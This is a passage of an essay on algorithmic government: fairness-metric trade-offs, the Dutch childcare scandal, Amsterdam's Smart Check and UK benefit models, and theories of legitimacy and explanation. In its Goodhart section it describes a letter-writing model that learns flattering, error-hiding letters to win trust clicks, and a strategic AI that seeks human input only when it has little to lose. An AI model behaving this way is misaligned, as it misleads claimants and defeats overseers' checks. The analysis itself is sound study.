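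Moon, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, found something similar at a large Canadian child-welfare agency. Their language tools could follow the progress of a case but failed to detect developments that called for judgement grounded in social-work training, which was where the staff most wanted help. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) divides the work similarly, with models handling simple, high-volume cases and assisting human experts in difficult ones.

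Better models may well move that line, but they would not refute the second premise, because Hart's argument does not depend on the judge being human. If a future model applies "good cause" wisely to the father, it will do so without anyone having specified what good cause is. The agency will have delegated the judgement to the model, much as it once delegated it to an official, and will equally need to find out how the model exercises it. The experiments do cast doubt on a further claim, often made alongside the premise, that only people can respond well to an unforeseen case.

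### Imitated signs and Goodhart's law

Nobody can see trustworthiness directly, so people go by signs such as a doctor's certificate or a polite letter. In *Trust in Signs* (2001), Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta pointed out that people must then decide whether to trust the signs. A dishonest party gains from displaying whatever signs people look for, so a sign is good evidence only if displaying it is worthwhile for honest parties but not for impostors.

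The economist Michael Spence had used the same idea in 1973 to explain why employers consider education. A qualification separates able applicants from others if earning it takes the others more effort than the higher wage is worth to them. Suppose a reputation for fairness is worth five million dollars to a benefit agency. Publishing a statement of ethical principles costs any agency about ten thousand dollars, so good and bad agencies will both do it. Letting outsiders recalculate a random sample of awards and correcting every error they find might cost a careful agency one million dollars and a careless one twenty million, so only the careful agency would volunteer to do it.

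A sign of trustworthiness can lose its value once a list requires it. Under Goodhart's law, as usually stated, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss economists' standard example, in which teachers whose pay depends on test scores spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is hard to score. Economists recommend weakening the reward for what can be measured, which goes against the instinct to add more metrics.

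Measuring trust itself can lead to the same result. Suppose an agency uses a language model to write letters about its decisions and trains the model to maximise the share of claimants who click "I trust this decision". Out of 1,000 decisions, 100 are wrong. The model can write in two styles:

- A plain letter shows the calculation. Of the people with a correct decision, 80 per cent click. Those with a wrong one can often see the mistake, so only 20 per cent of them click. Overall, 74 per cent click.
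- A soothing letter leaves out the calculation and mentions how carefully the agency considers every claim. People cannot tell whether the decision is right, and 85 per cent click in both groups.

Training favours the soothing letter because it gets more clicks. This can happen without the model or anyone at the agency intending to deceive. The agency then reports that trust has risen from 74 to 85 per cent, but among people with a wrong decision it has risen from 20 to 85 per cent. The measure has also become useless for finding mistakes. With plain letters, 260 people did not click, and 80 of them (31 per cent) had a wrong decision. With soothing letters, 150 do not click, and 15 of them (10 per cent) have a wrong decision, the same rate as among all claimants.

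In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour more agreeable answers.

Instead of rewarding clicks, the agency could train the model on whether claimants with a wrong decision went on to appeal, and the plain letter would then score highest. Measures are harder to corrupt when they closely track the intended outcome. If awards are checked by recalculating a random sample, for example, it is difficult to score well without paying people correctly. Goodhart's law is therefore less universal than its popular version implies. It applies most strongly to qualities such as care or openness, which an authority can easily appear to have when it does not.

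Asking for help is another sign that a system could imitate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI system's willingness to seek human input might indicate that its aims match those of its users, because a badly aligned system has more to lose from correction. They add that a strategic system could ask only when it has little to lose. An agency can do the same by sending thousands of routine cases to human review and letting the software decide the cases that might embarrass the agency. The third premise therefore holds for any sign that an untrustworthy party can produce without losing much.

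### Different reasons to trust the same system

Suppose a program calculates benefits correctly for 98 per cent of claimants. Its accuracy is 99 per cent for people on a regular salary, who make up nine-tenths of claimants, and 89 per cent for people who work irregular shifts. A salaried claimant has good reason to stop checking her payments, while a claimant who works irregular shifts has good reason to keep checking hers.

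A longer list could deal with this example by setting a minimum accuracy for each group, although measures of fairness can conflict. Other differences between people are harder to write as requirements. The same error may make one person skip a restaurant meal and another lose her flat. A family that the tax office once wrongly accused of fraud has evidence about the office that its neighbours lack. A refugee may care more about who else can see her file than about how quickly the agency answers.

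Lahusen and colleagues conclude that alignment cannot rely on a simple list of shared values, because values are plural, change over time and depend on the situation. They add that conditional distrust can be valuable in itself, since people who voice it through suitable channels help keep an authority in check.

This premise is the weakest of the four. Much of the variation is in whom it makes sense to trust, given what a person knows and stands to lose, and the agency could be equally trustworthy in every case. Baier's point that people trust someone *with something* also suggests that an authority could have separate lists, such as one for accurate payments to shift workers and another for the privacy of refugees. The premise therefore rules out a single label that declares a system trustworthy for everybody, but not a set of narrower claims that specify who can count on the system and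 for what.

### Requirements that leave room for judgement

A list of requirements can include ways to deal with some of its own gaps. Bovens and Zouridis proposed that agencies with automated systems adopt hardship clauses, which let people raise circumstances that the program does not cover. They also suggested a charter guaranteeing that staff will assess anyone's individual situation on request. Finally, they suggested giving the public access to the decision trees so that outsiders can find mistakes.

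An inspector can check whether a hardship clause exists, how long people wait for an answer, and whether the official who answers has the power to lift a suspension. These conditions would have helped Dana, and they would help the father too, although nobody who wrote them had thought of him. But they can't ensure that the official listens to him or decides sensibly. An agency could pass the inspection while granting no one relief under its hardship clause, or while granting it to whoever complains the loudest. To find out whether officials decide sensibly, somebody would have to read the letters people sent in and judge whether the answers were good.

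## Measures of fairness that cannot all be met

An agency could add equal treatment of different groups to its requirements, and an inspector could check it by counting wrong flags. But the inspector could count them in several ways, and if one group's claims contain more errors than another's, no realistic system does well on every measure.

Suppose Dana's agency wants its model to treat two groups of claimants equally, such as citizens and foreigners. Three measures come up most often:

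- Equal predictive value means that a flag is equally reliable in both groups. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged claims that really contain an error.
- Equal false positive rates mean that people with correct claims run the same risk in both groups. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of correct claims that the model flags.
- Equal false negative rates mean that errors escape equally often in both groups. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of faulty claims that the model misses.

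The official who opens the flagged files would probably care most about the first measure, because he wants a flag to mean the same thing for every claimant. Dana, whose claim was correct, would care more about the second.

### Where the conflict comes from

The three measures are connected through the base rate, written *p*, which is the share of a group's claims that contain an error. For a group with *N* claims, the connection follows in four steps:

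1. *pN* claims are faulty and (1 − *p*)*N* are correct.
2. The model finds all the faulty claims except those it misses, which makes *pN* × (1 − FNR) correct flags.
3. Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. If half of all flags are right, for example, there is one wrong flag for each correct one.
4. Multiplying the results of steps 2 and 3 gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the number of correct claims gives the false positive rate:

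FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used this relationship to explain a dispute about criminal risk scores.

In a hypothetical example, a model checks 1,000 claims from each of two groups, and 20 per cent of the first group's claims and 10 per cent of the second's contain errors. In both groups the model finds 60 per cent of the errors, and half its flags are right. In the first group it finds 120 of the 200 errors and wrongly flags 120 of the 800 correct claims (15 per cent). In the second it finds 60 of the 100 errors and wrongly flags 60 of the 900 correct claims (6.7 per cent). A person who submits a correct claim is therefore more than twice as likely to face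 a review in the first group as in the second.

The agency could try to equalise a different pair of measures, but then the third would differ:

| Equal in both groups | What differs | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of flags right, 60% of errors found | Correct claims wrongly flagged | 15% | 6.7% |
| 50% of flags right, 6.7% of correct claims flagged | Errors found | 27% | 60% |
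| 60% of errors found, 6.7% of correct claims flagged | Flags that are right | 69% | 50% |

In the top row, the first group has an obvious complaint. In the middle row, the second group can object that the agency catches most of the second group's errors but misses most of the first group's. In the bottom row, half the flags on people in the second group are wrong, yet officials may treat those flags the same as any others.

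Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. Their three conditions are that scores are calibrated in each group, that faulty claims have the same average score in both groups, and that correct claims do too. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, *p*. If *x* is the average score of the group's correct claims and *y* is that of its faulty claims, then *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, which rearranges to *x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). So if *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which makes the left side undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly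 perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

Chouldechova examined a dispute about COMPAS, an American program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The program's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants supported both claims. Because the recorded reoffending rate was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones, equally reliable ratings had to produce unequal error rates. But such records usually count arrests, so if the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the recorded rates already include that bias.

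### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

How much unequal error rates matter depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Many fell into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

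The tax administration had used a machine-learning model since 2013 to score applications, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The model took into account whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, a practice the Dutch Data Protection Authority found unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. The model therefore made checks more likely for foreign parents, but it did not decide what they owed. Fraud investigators, rather than the model, selected some of the victims, stopping the benefits of hundreds of families because they used a childminding agency that was under suspicion.

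The size of the debts resulted from the law and how the authorities interpreted it. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and those who could not prove they had paid their full share could lose the whole year's benefit. In a hypothetical case, a mother who received €10,000 and paid €200 too little of her own share would have to repay the full €10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019.

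Chouldechova's analysis of penalties helps to separate the two causes. If people who are flagged receive a harsh penalty and everyone else a mild one, the average difference in penalty between two groups is the difference in their flagging rates multiplied by the difference between the penalties. In the example above, honest claimants in the first group are 8.3 percentage points more likely to be wrongly flagged. If each wrong flag led to a demand for €10,000, they would lose about €830 more on average than honest claimants in the second group. With demands of €200, the difference would be about €17. Under the Dutch repayment rule, even a balanced model would have ruined families, though it would have spread the harm more evenly. If repayments had been proportionate, most victims of a biased model could have recovered, but the model would still have been discriminatory.

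### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019, and its officials wanted to avoid another scandal. The model was meant to take over from caseworkers in choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors among them and save €2.4 million a year.

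The Smart Check project took nearly every precaution that guides to responsible AI recommend. The model used 15 facts, including assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The consultancy Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project. *Researchworthiness*, the project's official entry in the public Algorithm Register, also describes training against automation bias and three employees who would in turn check the flag, investigate the application and make the decision.

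The Participation Council, whose 15 members include benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed the experiment. Its criticism led the city to drop several variables, including age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that the model was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city continued the experiment despite these objections.

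To judge fairness, officials chose a fourth measure, the false positive share, which is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by all applicants in the group. They wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the results of the first version on several measures:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
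|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags (1 − PPV) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. These figures imply base rates of about 60 per cent for non-Dutch and 47 per cent for Dutch applicants. Both are far above the roughly 7 per cent of beneficiaries whom caseworkers normally flagged. The city had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, more than half of them labelled "investigation worthy". The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation, so the difference between the groups may partly reflect the investigators' attitudes.

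The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts investigated the flagged ones again, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

The developers responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. Among applications worth investigating, they gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. They did the opposite for the remaining applications. The false positive shares of the two groups became almost equal, but the gap in the reliability of flags between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, as did the model's existing bias against full-time parents.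 Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that balancing two large groups could leave smaller ones, such as migrant women, worse off.

When Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 live applications in the summer of 2023, the bias changed direction. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more applications to investigators than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more reliable than theirs.

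Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low because faulty applications were much more common in the training data than in real life. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias reversed. Some of the reversal may have been due to chance. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in seven even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women.

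The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city estimates that it had spent about €535,000. Applications went back to caseworkers, who had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals when the city tested them. The public register now marks Smart Check as out of use, but an entry last changed in September 2025 still includes the claim, contradicted by the pilot's results, that the model picks applications better than staff do.

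### Britain's benefit reviews

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) judges fairness in another way. Since 2021 it has used a model to score requests for Universal Credit advances, which give new claimants money before their first regular payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares groups by how often the model flags their requests and how often officials then refuse the flagged requests as fraudulent. The department considers it a good sign if a group that is flagged more often also has a higher share of correct flags.

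Claimants under 35 met this standard when compared with those aged 35 to 44. In some other age groups, the model flagged more people but was right less often, which is hard to defend on any measure. It also flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, and its flags were equally reliable for both, which was Northpointe's defence of COMPAS. But because the model flagged non-UK applicants more often and was wrong about the same proportion of those it flagged, it wrongly flagged a larger share of all non-UK applicants, so it would fail Amsterdam's test.

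The department promised to retrain the model but found "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept it in use. Of the nine characteristics that equality law protects, the department could examine only age, because too few flagged claimants had answered its equality questions. Its argument about the consequences of a flag is better, because officials do not see the score, random requests are mixed in with the flagged ones, and the median delay for a flagged request that officials approve is one day.

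A much larger programme, Targeted Case Reviews, checks existing Universal Credit claims. DWP's *TCR Update* (2022) describes a plan to compare randomly chosen claims with claims picked by risk rules, to find "the most lucrative". In 2026 the department was testing a machine-learning model to help select claims, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Staff still decide the cases, and some of the selection criteria are confidential.

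Critics at the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, objected that only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) gives almost the same figure, 20 per cent for 2024–25, and adds that the department had expected more. The disagreement is therefore about what the figure means. It is the predictive value of the existing selection, so for each person whose claim was wrong, about four others were reviewed and had no error. It does not measure the new model. To do that, the department would have to compare the model's selections with both random ones and those made by the current rules.

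Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 1.15 million reviews and £581 million in savings since August 2022. That is about £500 a review. Peter Schofield, then permanent secretary, had told MPs that the reviews initially returned £7 for every £1 spent. He later corrected this, saying the department had only expected that return.

The savings do not account for the burden on claimants. DWP stresses that the reviews are not fraud investigations, but Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues (2023) warned in *Targeted Case Reviews* that the reviews would burden many vulnerable people and probably distress some of them. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of the scheme, draws on interviews with 22 claimants, too few to show how common such problems are.

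Base rates in Britain also depend on how officials classify mistakes. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) objects that the department sometimes blames claimants for failing to declare income from other benefits that its own records show. A model trained on those labels would learn to associate the department's oversights with claimants. Base rates also change over time. Universal Credit overpayments fell from 9.7 to 8.5 per cent of spending in a year, mainly because fraud involving earnings fell. If overpayments fall more in one group than in another, a model balanced on last year's claims may no longer be balanced.

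### Whether unequal rates are unfair

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that most of these measures are not requirements of fairness. In a version of his main example, everyone holds a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and a program predicts heads if that chance is above 50 per cent. Room A has 80 coins with a 60 per cent chance and 20 with a 20 per cent chance, while room B has 20 of the first kind and 80 of the second. The program ignores the rooms and uses all the information there is about each coin, so it is hard to see how it could be fairer. Its predictions of heads are right 60 per cent of the time in both rooms. But among coins that land tails, it wrongly predicts heads for an average of 67 per cent in room A and 11 per cent in room B.

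A lottery creates a similar problem for equal predictive value. If Dana's agency reviewed a random tenth of all claims, it would find errors in 20 per cent of the first group's reviewed claims and 10 per cent of the second's. Hardly anyone would say the lottery wronged the second group.

These examples show that unequal rates do not prove unfairness, but they are less reassuring about real systems, whose labels may be inaccurate. The coins are labelled correctly, whereas Amsterdam's labels came from investigators who may have been harsher towards some groups. If they were, a gap in error rates may be the only visible sign of their bias. An agency that finds such a gap has good reason to examine its labels before it defends its model.

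The conflict may also be small in practice. If the base rates in the worked example were 11 and 10 per cent instead of 20 and 10, the false positive rates would be 7.4 and 6.7 per cent, a difference few people would worry about. Better prediction also helps. If nine in ten flags were right, the original groups would have false positive rates of 1.7 and 0.7 per cent. The first group's rate would still be more than twice the second's, but far fewer people would be wrongly flagged. In Smart Check's first version, however, the gap was 18 percentage points, so the conflict there was not small.

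Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human officials. The question is fair because the result that Kleinberg and colleagues proved also applies to officials, and Amsterdam returned to a process it knew to be biased. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times. This is still not an argument for Smart Check, which caused more investigations without finding errors more reliably.

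The British advances model has a stronger claim, because its flags are about three times as likely to find fraud as random checks. Suppose random checks find fraud in 5 per cent of requests and the model's flags in 15 per cent. To find 150 frauds, the department would need 3,000 random checks, 2,850 of them on honest people, or 1,000 flags, 850 of them on honest people. A minority that makes up a fifth of honest applicants would undergo 570 needless checks under random selection, but only 425 under the model, even if half of the model's wrong flags fell on that minority. Its members might reasonably prefer the biased model to random checks, though this comparison leaves out experienced officials, who might or might not choose better than either.

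### Who should choose the measure

Data cannot settle how many needless reviews are worth accepting to catch one more error. For criminal risk scores, Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. Where a high score brings help instead of a penalty, the people the program misses lose out, so equal false negative rates may matter most. Choosing a measure is a political decision because it determines which mistakes the state will tolerate and who will be harmed by them.

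*Promises and Pitfalls of Algorithm Use by State Authorities* (Haeri, Hartmann et al., 2022) assigns the decision whether the state should use a system at all to elected politicians, but places fairness measures in the later design stage. It also notes that decisions to adopt these systems often begin at lower levels of the administration. In Amsterdam, the elected city council learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Council member Elisabeth IJmker later complained that the city had never had a political debate about what counts as bias.

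A public decision about which measure of fairness to use would give the groups that stand to lose a chance to object before the system starts. But a vote would not make every choice fair, because a majority could pick the measure that suits it best. Discrimination law has to limit what the majority can choose.

An agency that promises claimants only that its system is fair invites them to trust it for something it may be unable to deliver. It could instead publish the measure it chose, its reasons, and the results on the measures it rejected. People in the group with more wrong flags would still have reason to be wary of the selection, but they could trust the agency to be honest about it. In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the Public Accounts Committee, makes a similar case for openness, warning that government will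 fail with these tools if the public does not trust them.

The agency can also reduce the harm from false positives by using flags for a different purpose. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. The DWP estimates, according to the National Audit Office, that British claimants missed out on £3.7 billion in 2025–26 because of their own mistakes. If a model were used to find those claimants, someone flagged by mistake might spend a few minutes on an unnecessary letter.

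## Legitimacy and the reasons owed to the citizen

An agency that publishes its error rates for each group gives claimants information about the system as a whole. A claimant it refuses will usually want to know why it refused her. Whether she is entitled to an answer depends on what gives the agency the right to decide.

Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, describes legitimacy as the property that coercive public decisions need if they are to exercise rightful authority over people's lives. Legitimacy differs from acceptance. Many Australians accepted illegitimate decisions when they paid Robodebt demands that the government had no right to make. Legitimacy also differs from trust, because a lawful ruling binds even a litigant who distrusts the judge. Flórez Rojas (2025), in *Algocracy in the Judiciary*, defines the legitimacy of courts that use algorithms as the justification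 of their authority, and trust as people's response to how those courts behave.

People may accept a poor algorithm if they trust the authority using it. In a survey of 2,661 Germans, Wenzelburger et al. (2024) found that acceptance of an algorithm depended far more on trust in the organisation using it, and on how much the problem mattered to respondents, than on how well the algorithm performed.

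### A tribunal that is always right

Suppose a country replaces its benefit tribunal with a program that reads the file and prints either "appeal allowed" or "appeal dismissed". Every result is legally correct. An appeal takes a minute and costs almost nothing, but the program never gives reasons. Dana appeals over an old payment and gets a letter that states only the result.

Dana has lost nothing the law entitled her to, and reasons could not have helped her find a mistake, because there was none. Most people would probably still feel that something was wrong. One explanation is that Dana doesn't know the program is always right, so for all she can tell, it decides at random. But even if engineers had proved that it never errs, and everyone knew this, Dana still couldn't tell what to do differently next time, such as whether to declare a loan from her sister. Voters couldn't see how the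 law treats people either, so they might never notice that it needs changing.

The bigger difficulty is that "always right" assumes every appeal already has a right answer. If Hart was correct about open texture, the law does not settle some appeals until somebody decides them. Whether a father at his daughter's hospital bed has "good cause" for missing a deadline may be one of those questions. A program that decides such a question makes law, but nobody can find out what that law is. A human tribunal also makes law, but it writes down its reasons, so later claimants can rely on them and parliament can overrule them. Alignment therefore requires more than good outcomes, because in unsettled cases what counts as a good outcome depends partly on who decides and how openly.

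An instrumentalist, who judges procedures only by their results, would reply that the state owes people accurate and cheap decisions, and that reasons are only a means to that end. Suppose a human tribunal hears 1,000 appeals a year, takes eight months over each, and gets 80 wrong. Its written reasons help people overturn 50 of those errors, which leaves 30. A program that gives no reasons gets 10 of the same appeals wrong and answers overnight. In that case, a government that insists on reasons leaves 20 more people with the wrong result and makes everyone wait months.

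Danaher objects that if only results mattered, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever this made its verdicts more accurate. He concedes that an instrumentalist could count the witnesses' suffering among the results. Caring only about procedure also leads to odd conclusions, because a respectful process can produce terrible decisions. He therefore prefers a mixed view, on which both results and procedure matter. The 20 people are then a real argument for the silent program, but it remains open how much accuracy would make up for the loss of reasons.

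### The algocracy argument

Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean government organised around computer algorithms that structure and limit what people can do within it. He does not mean machines seizing power. He is concerned about opacity, meaning that people cannot understand the basis of a decision even when nobody is hiding it. He sets aside the worry that authorities collect data covertly.

He models his argument on one by the philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If good outcomes make decisions legitimate, and some people are better at recognising good outcomes, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund rejects this conclusion because a legitimate procedure must rest on reasons that the people subject to it can understand. Danaher thinks governments may come to favour software for its superior results in the same way, and that the same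 objection applies:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits the scope for participation and comprehension.
3. So reliance on these systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf space is free. The workers know that this saves room, but they can't find anything unless the software plots a route for them. He fears that public administration could start with systems that are easy to follow and drift into the same condition.

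The first premise does not specify how much people need to understand. Danaher argues that taxpayers must not only know that a program picks out likely tax evaders but also be able to scrutinise the factors it uses, though not in fine detail. Amsterdam's list of the 15 facts in its Smart Check model would partly meet this requirement. An applicant could object to the city's use of previous benefits, for example, but she could not tell how much that had counted in her case.

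Danaher supports the second premise by observing that trade secrets and official secrecy protect many systems, that learned models often cannot be explained in ordinary language, and that programmers build new software on top of old until no individual understands the whole. These observations apply better to learned models than to rules programs. New Zealand's software suspends a benefit when a client does not reply in time. Anyone can understand that rule, probably more easily than the habits of the officials the software replaced. Claimants never participated much in benefit decisions beyond answering questions and appealing, so they mainly stand to lose the chance to argue with somebody.

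*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues, against Danaher, that opacity makes a decision illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations towards the public. If Dana has a right to a hearing, an agency that cannot tell her what evidence to answer violates that right, whereas an Amazon worker has no comparable right to understand how the shelves are organized. This account improves on Danaher's because it explains why the same degree of opacity can be harmless in one place and objectionable in another, but it requires someone to specify which explanations people have a right to.

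Danaher does not want governments to dismantle these systems. Understaffed tax offices can use them to find evasion that officials would miss. He also discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Zarsky suspects that some of the unease about automation comes from a majority that benefits from this bias. Danaher doesn't endorse Zarsky's argument, since programmers can build their own biases into software, but he thinks any loss of comprehension has to be weighed against such gains.

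He is pessimistic about remedies. A human reviewer cannot help if she can't interpret the system either. If only experts can interpret it, citizens must take the experts' word, which brings back epistocracy. He also considers giving everyone a personal AI assistant to examine official algorithms, but notes that the strongest chess players often made poor partners for a computer because they second-guessed it too much. Citizens who did well with an assistant might likewise do so by deferring to it.

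Danaher is too hard on experts here. Claimants have always needed welfare lawyers to understand benefit law, and few people think this makes the law illegitimate. He accepts that such dependence is normal but calls it a compromise that people should overcome if they can. It seems more important that the lawyer works for the claimant and that the agency has written something down for the lawyer to read.

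### Explanation as a democratic duty

The political philosopher Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts from power. He asks what those who govern use it for, how they use it, and who gave them the right. He calls the standard for "how" procedural legitimacy and the standard for "who" proper authority, so legitimacy in Danaher's broader sense covers both. His argument runs roughly as follows:

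1. People who govern with computational systems have one-way control over others. Such control is in tension with individual freedom, with people's standing as equals, and with a community's control over its own affairs.
2. When the stakes are high, governing power is therefore permissible only if those who hold it pursue good ends, follow proper procedures and have the community's authorisation. (Lazar allows exceptions for extremely valuable goals.)
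3. The powerful meet the standards of procedure and authorisation only if members of the community can determine that they do.
4. Members can determine this only if the powerful can explain how decisions came about and who made them.
5. So those who govern with these systems owe the community explanations.

Lazar calls the third premise the publicity requirement, and most of the argument depends on it. He imagines a town that uses a program to choose 100 litter constables at random, in secret and without keeping a record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up rubbish she did not drop. The constable cannot show that he has any authority over her, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any.

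The premise may seem too strong. If a fire destroyed a tribunal's archive, nobody could check last year's rulings, but it would be strange to say that they were no longer legitimate. Lazar can answer that he is mainly concerned with decision systems as a whole, and with whether explanations are possible when someone asks for them. A tribunal that keeps records and loses them by accident differs from one that never kept any.

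The fourth premise does not require anyone to explain the inner workings of a neural network. Lazar asks for what a reasonably competent citizen needs in order to judge whether the authority is governing properly. Applied to Dana's agency, that would include:

- the rules the software applies, and any changes somebody made to fit them into a program
- the data behind the model, and whether it is appropriate evidence for this decision
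- whether the result would change if only a morally irrelevant fact, such as race, were different
- whether a small change in the data, or an equally good alternative model, would reverse the result
- which people made the choices that led to the result, and who authorised them.

Dana's agency could supply nearly all of this if it had bought the right to test its vendor's model.

Lazar thinks the agency owes these explanations mainly to the political community. If a decision was right on its merits, he argues, the person concerned often has no valid complaint, but everyone else can still complain that somebody exercised power improperly. This fits the silent tribunal rather well, since Dana deserved to lose her appeal and the public therefore has a stronger complaint than she does. Other philosophers, including Kate Vredenburgh, defend an individual right to explanation, and Lazar regards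 this right as complementary to his own argument.

He also answers the instrumentalist. Most patients would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain. But researchers can test treatments in trials, and patients have good reasons to trust their doctors, who usually want the same outcome they do. These conditions are often absent when the state decides. If a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts that he will reoffend, nobody will learn what the defendant would have done if released.

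This reply is stronger for some decisions than for others. Officials can recalculate a sample of benefit payments, so an opaque calculator that always matches their results is not very worrying. They cannot check in the same way whether someone had "good cause" or whether an asylum seeker is telling the truth. We can know that the silent program makes only 10 errors in 1,000 appeals only if somebody has decided those appeals again and given reasons that other lawyers could check. The instrumentalist therefore needs reasons too, though only for a sample of decisions.

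Another objection is that human officials don't really know why they decide as they do, and make up their reasons afterwards. Lazar rejects this bleak view of human reasoning. He also points out that, without knowing anyone's private motives, an institution can show which procedure it followed, what evidence it used and whether it treated like cases alike.

### Cause, justification and the means to object

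Suppose the agency refuses Dana's claim for a month because its software has counted five weekly wages of 500 dollars, and the limit is 2,200 dollars a month. If she asks why, the agency could give her any of these answers:

- A causal explanation traces how the output came about. The program took the March tax record, added up five payments and compared the total of 2,500 with the limit.
- A legal justification gives the rule and the finding that support the decision. The law limits support to people who earn no more than 2,200 dollars a month, and Dana earned 2,500.
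- Information for contesting the decision tells her what she can challenge and how. The total includes five weekly wages, she can send payslips to show which weeks they cover, and she has 30 days to do so.

The legal justification might lead Dana to give up, since 2,500 dollars did enter her account in March. A complete causal explanation, with the code attached, could hide the fifth payday among hundreds of irrelevant lines. With the information for contesting the decision, she would get the money.

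The information most useful to the public may differ from what is most useful to the person who receives a decision. Robodebt's critics had to establish that the debts came from income averaging before they could ask whether the law permitted it. A citizen who never received a debt notice would have needed to know how the debts were calculated and whether that was lawful, but not the deadline for an appeal.

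Lazar explains that a justification cannot replace the causal account, because it can show that a decision was permissible without showing how anyone reached it. An official who dislikes an applicant's accent may refuse her and then notice that a document is missing from her file. The missing document might justify the refusal, but it didn't cause it, and he might have overlooked the same gap in someone else's file.

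Dana's risk score of 0.34 is harder to contest. It resulted from her job changes and her move, and the legal justification is that the agency may review any claim. These facts are accurate, so she has nothing to correct. She could object to the agency using such facts at all, but that is a complaint about the system, and she would need the sort of public explanation that Lazar describes. Schmude (2025), in *Explainability and Contestability for the Responsible Use of Public Sector AI*, also distinguishes helping people understand a system from enabling them to challenge it, and warns that both have to suit people with no technical background.

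### Openness and well-placed trust

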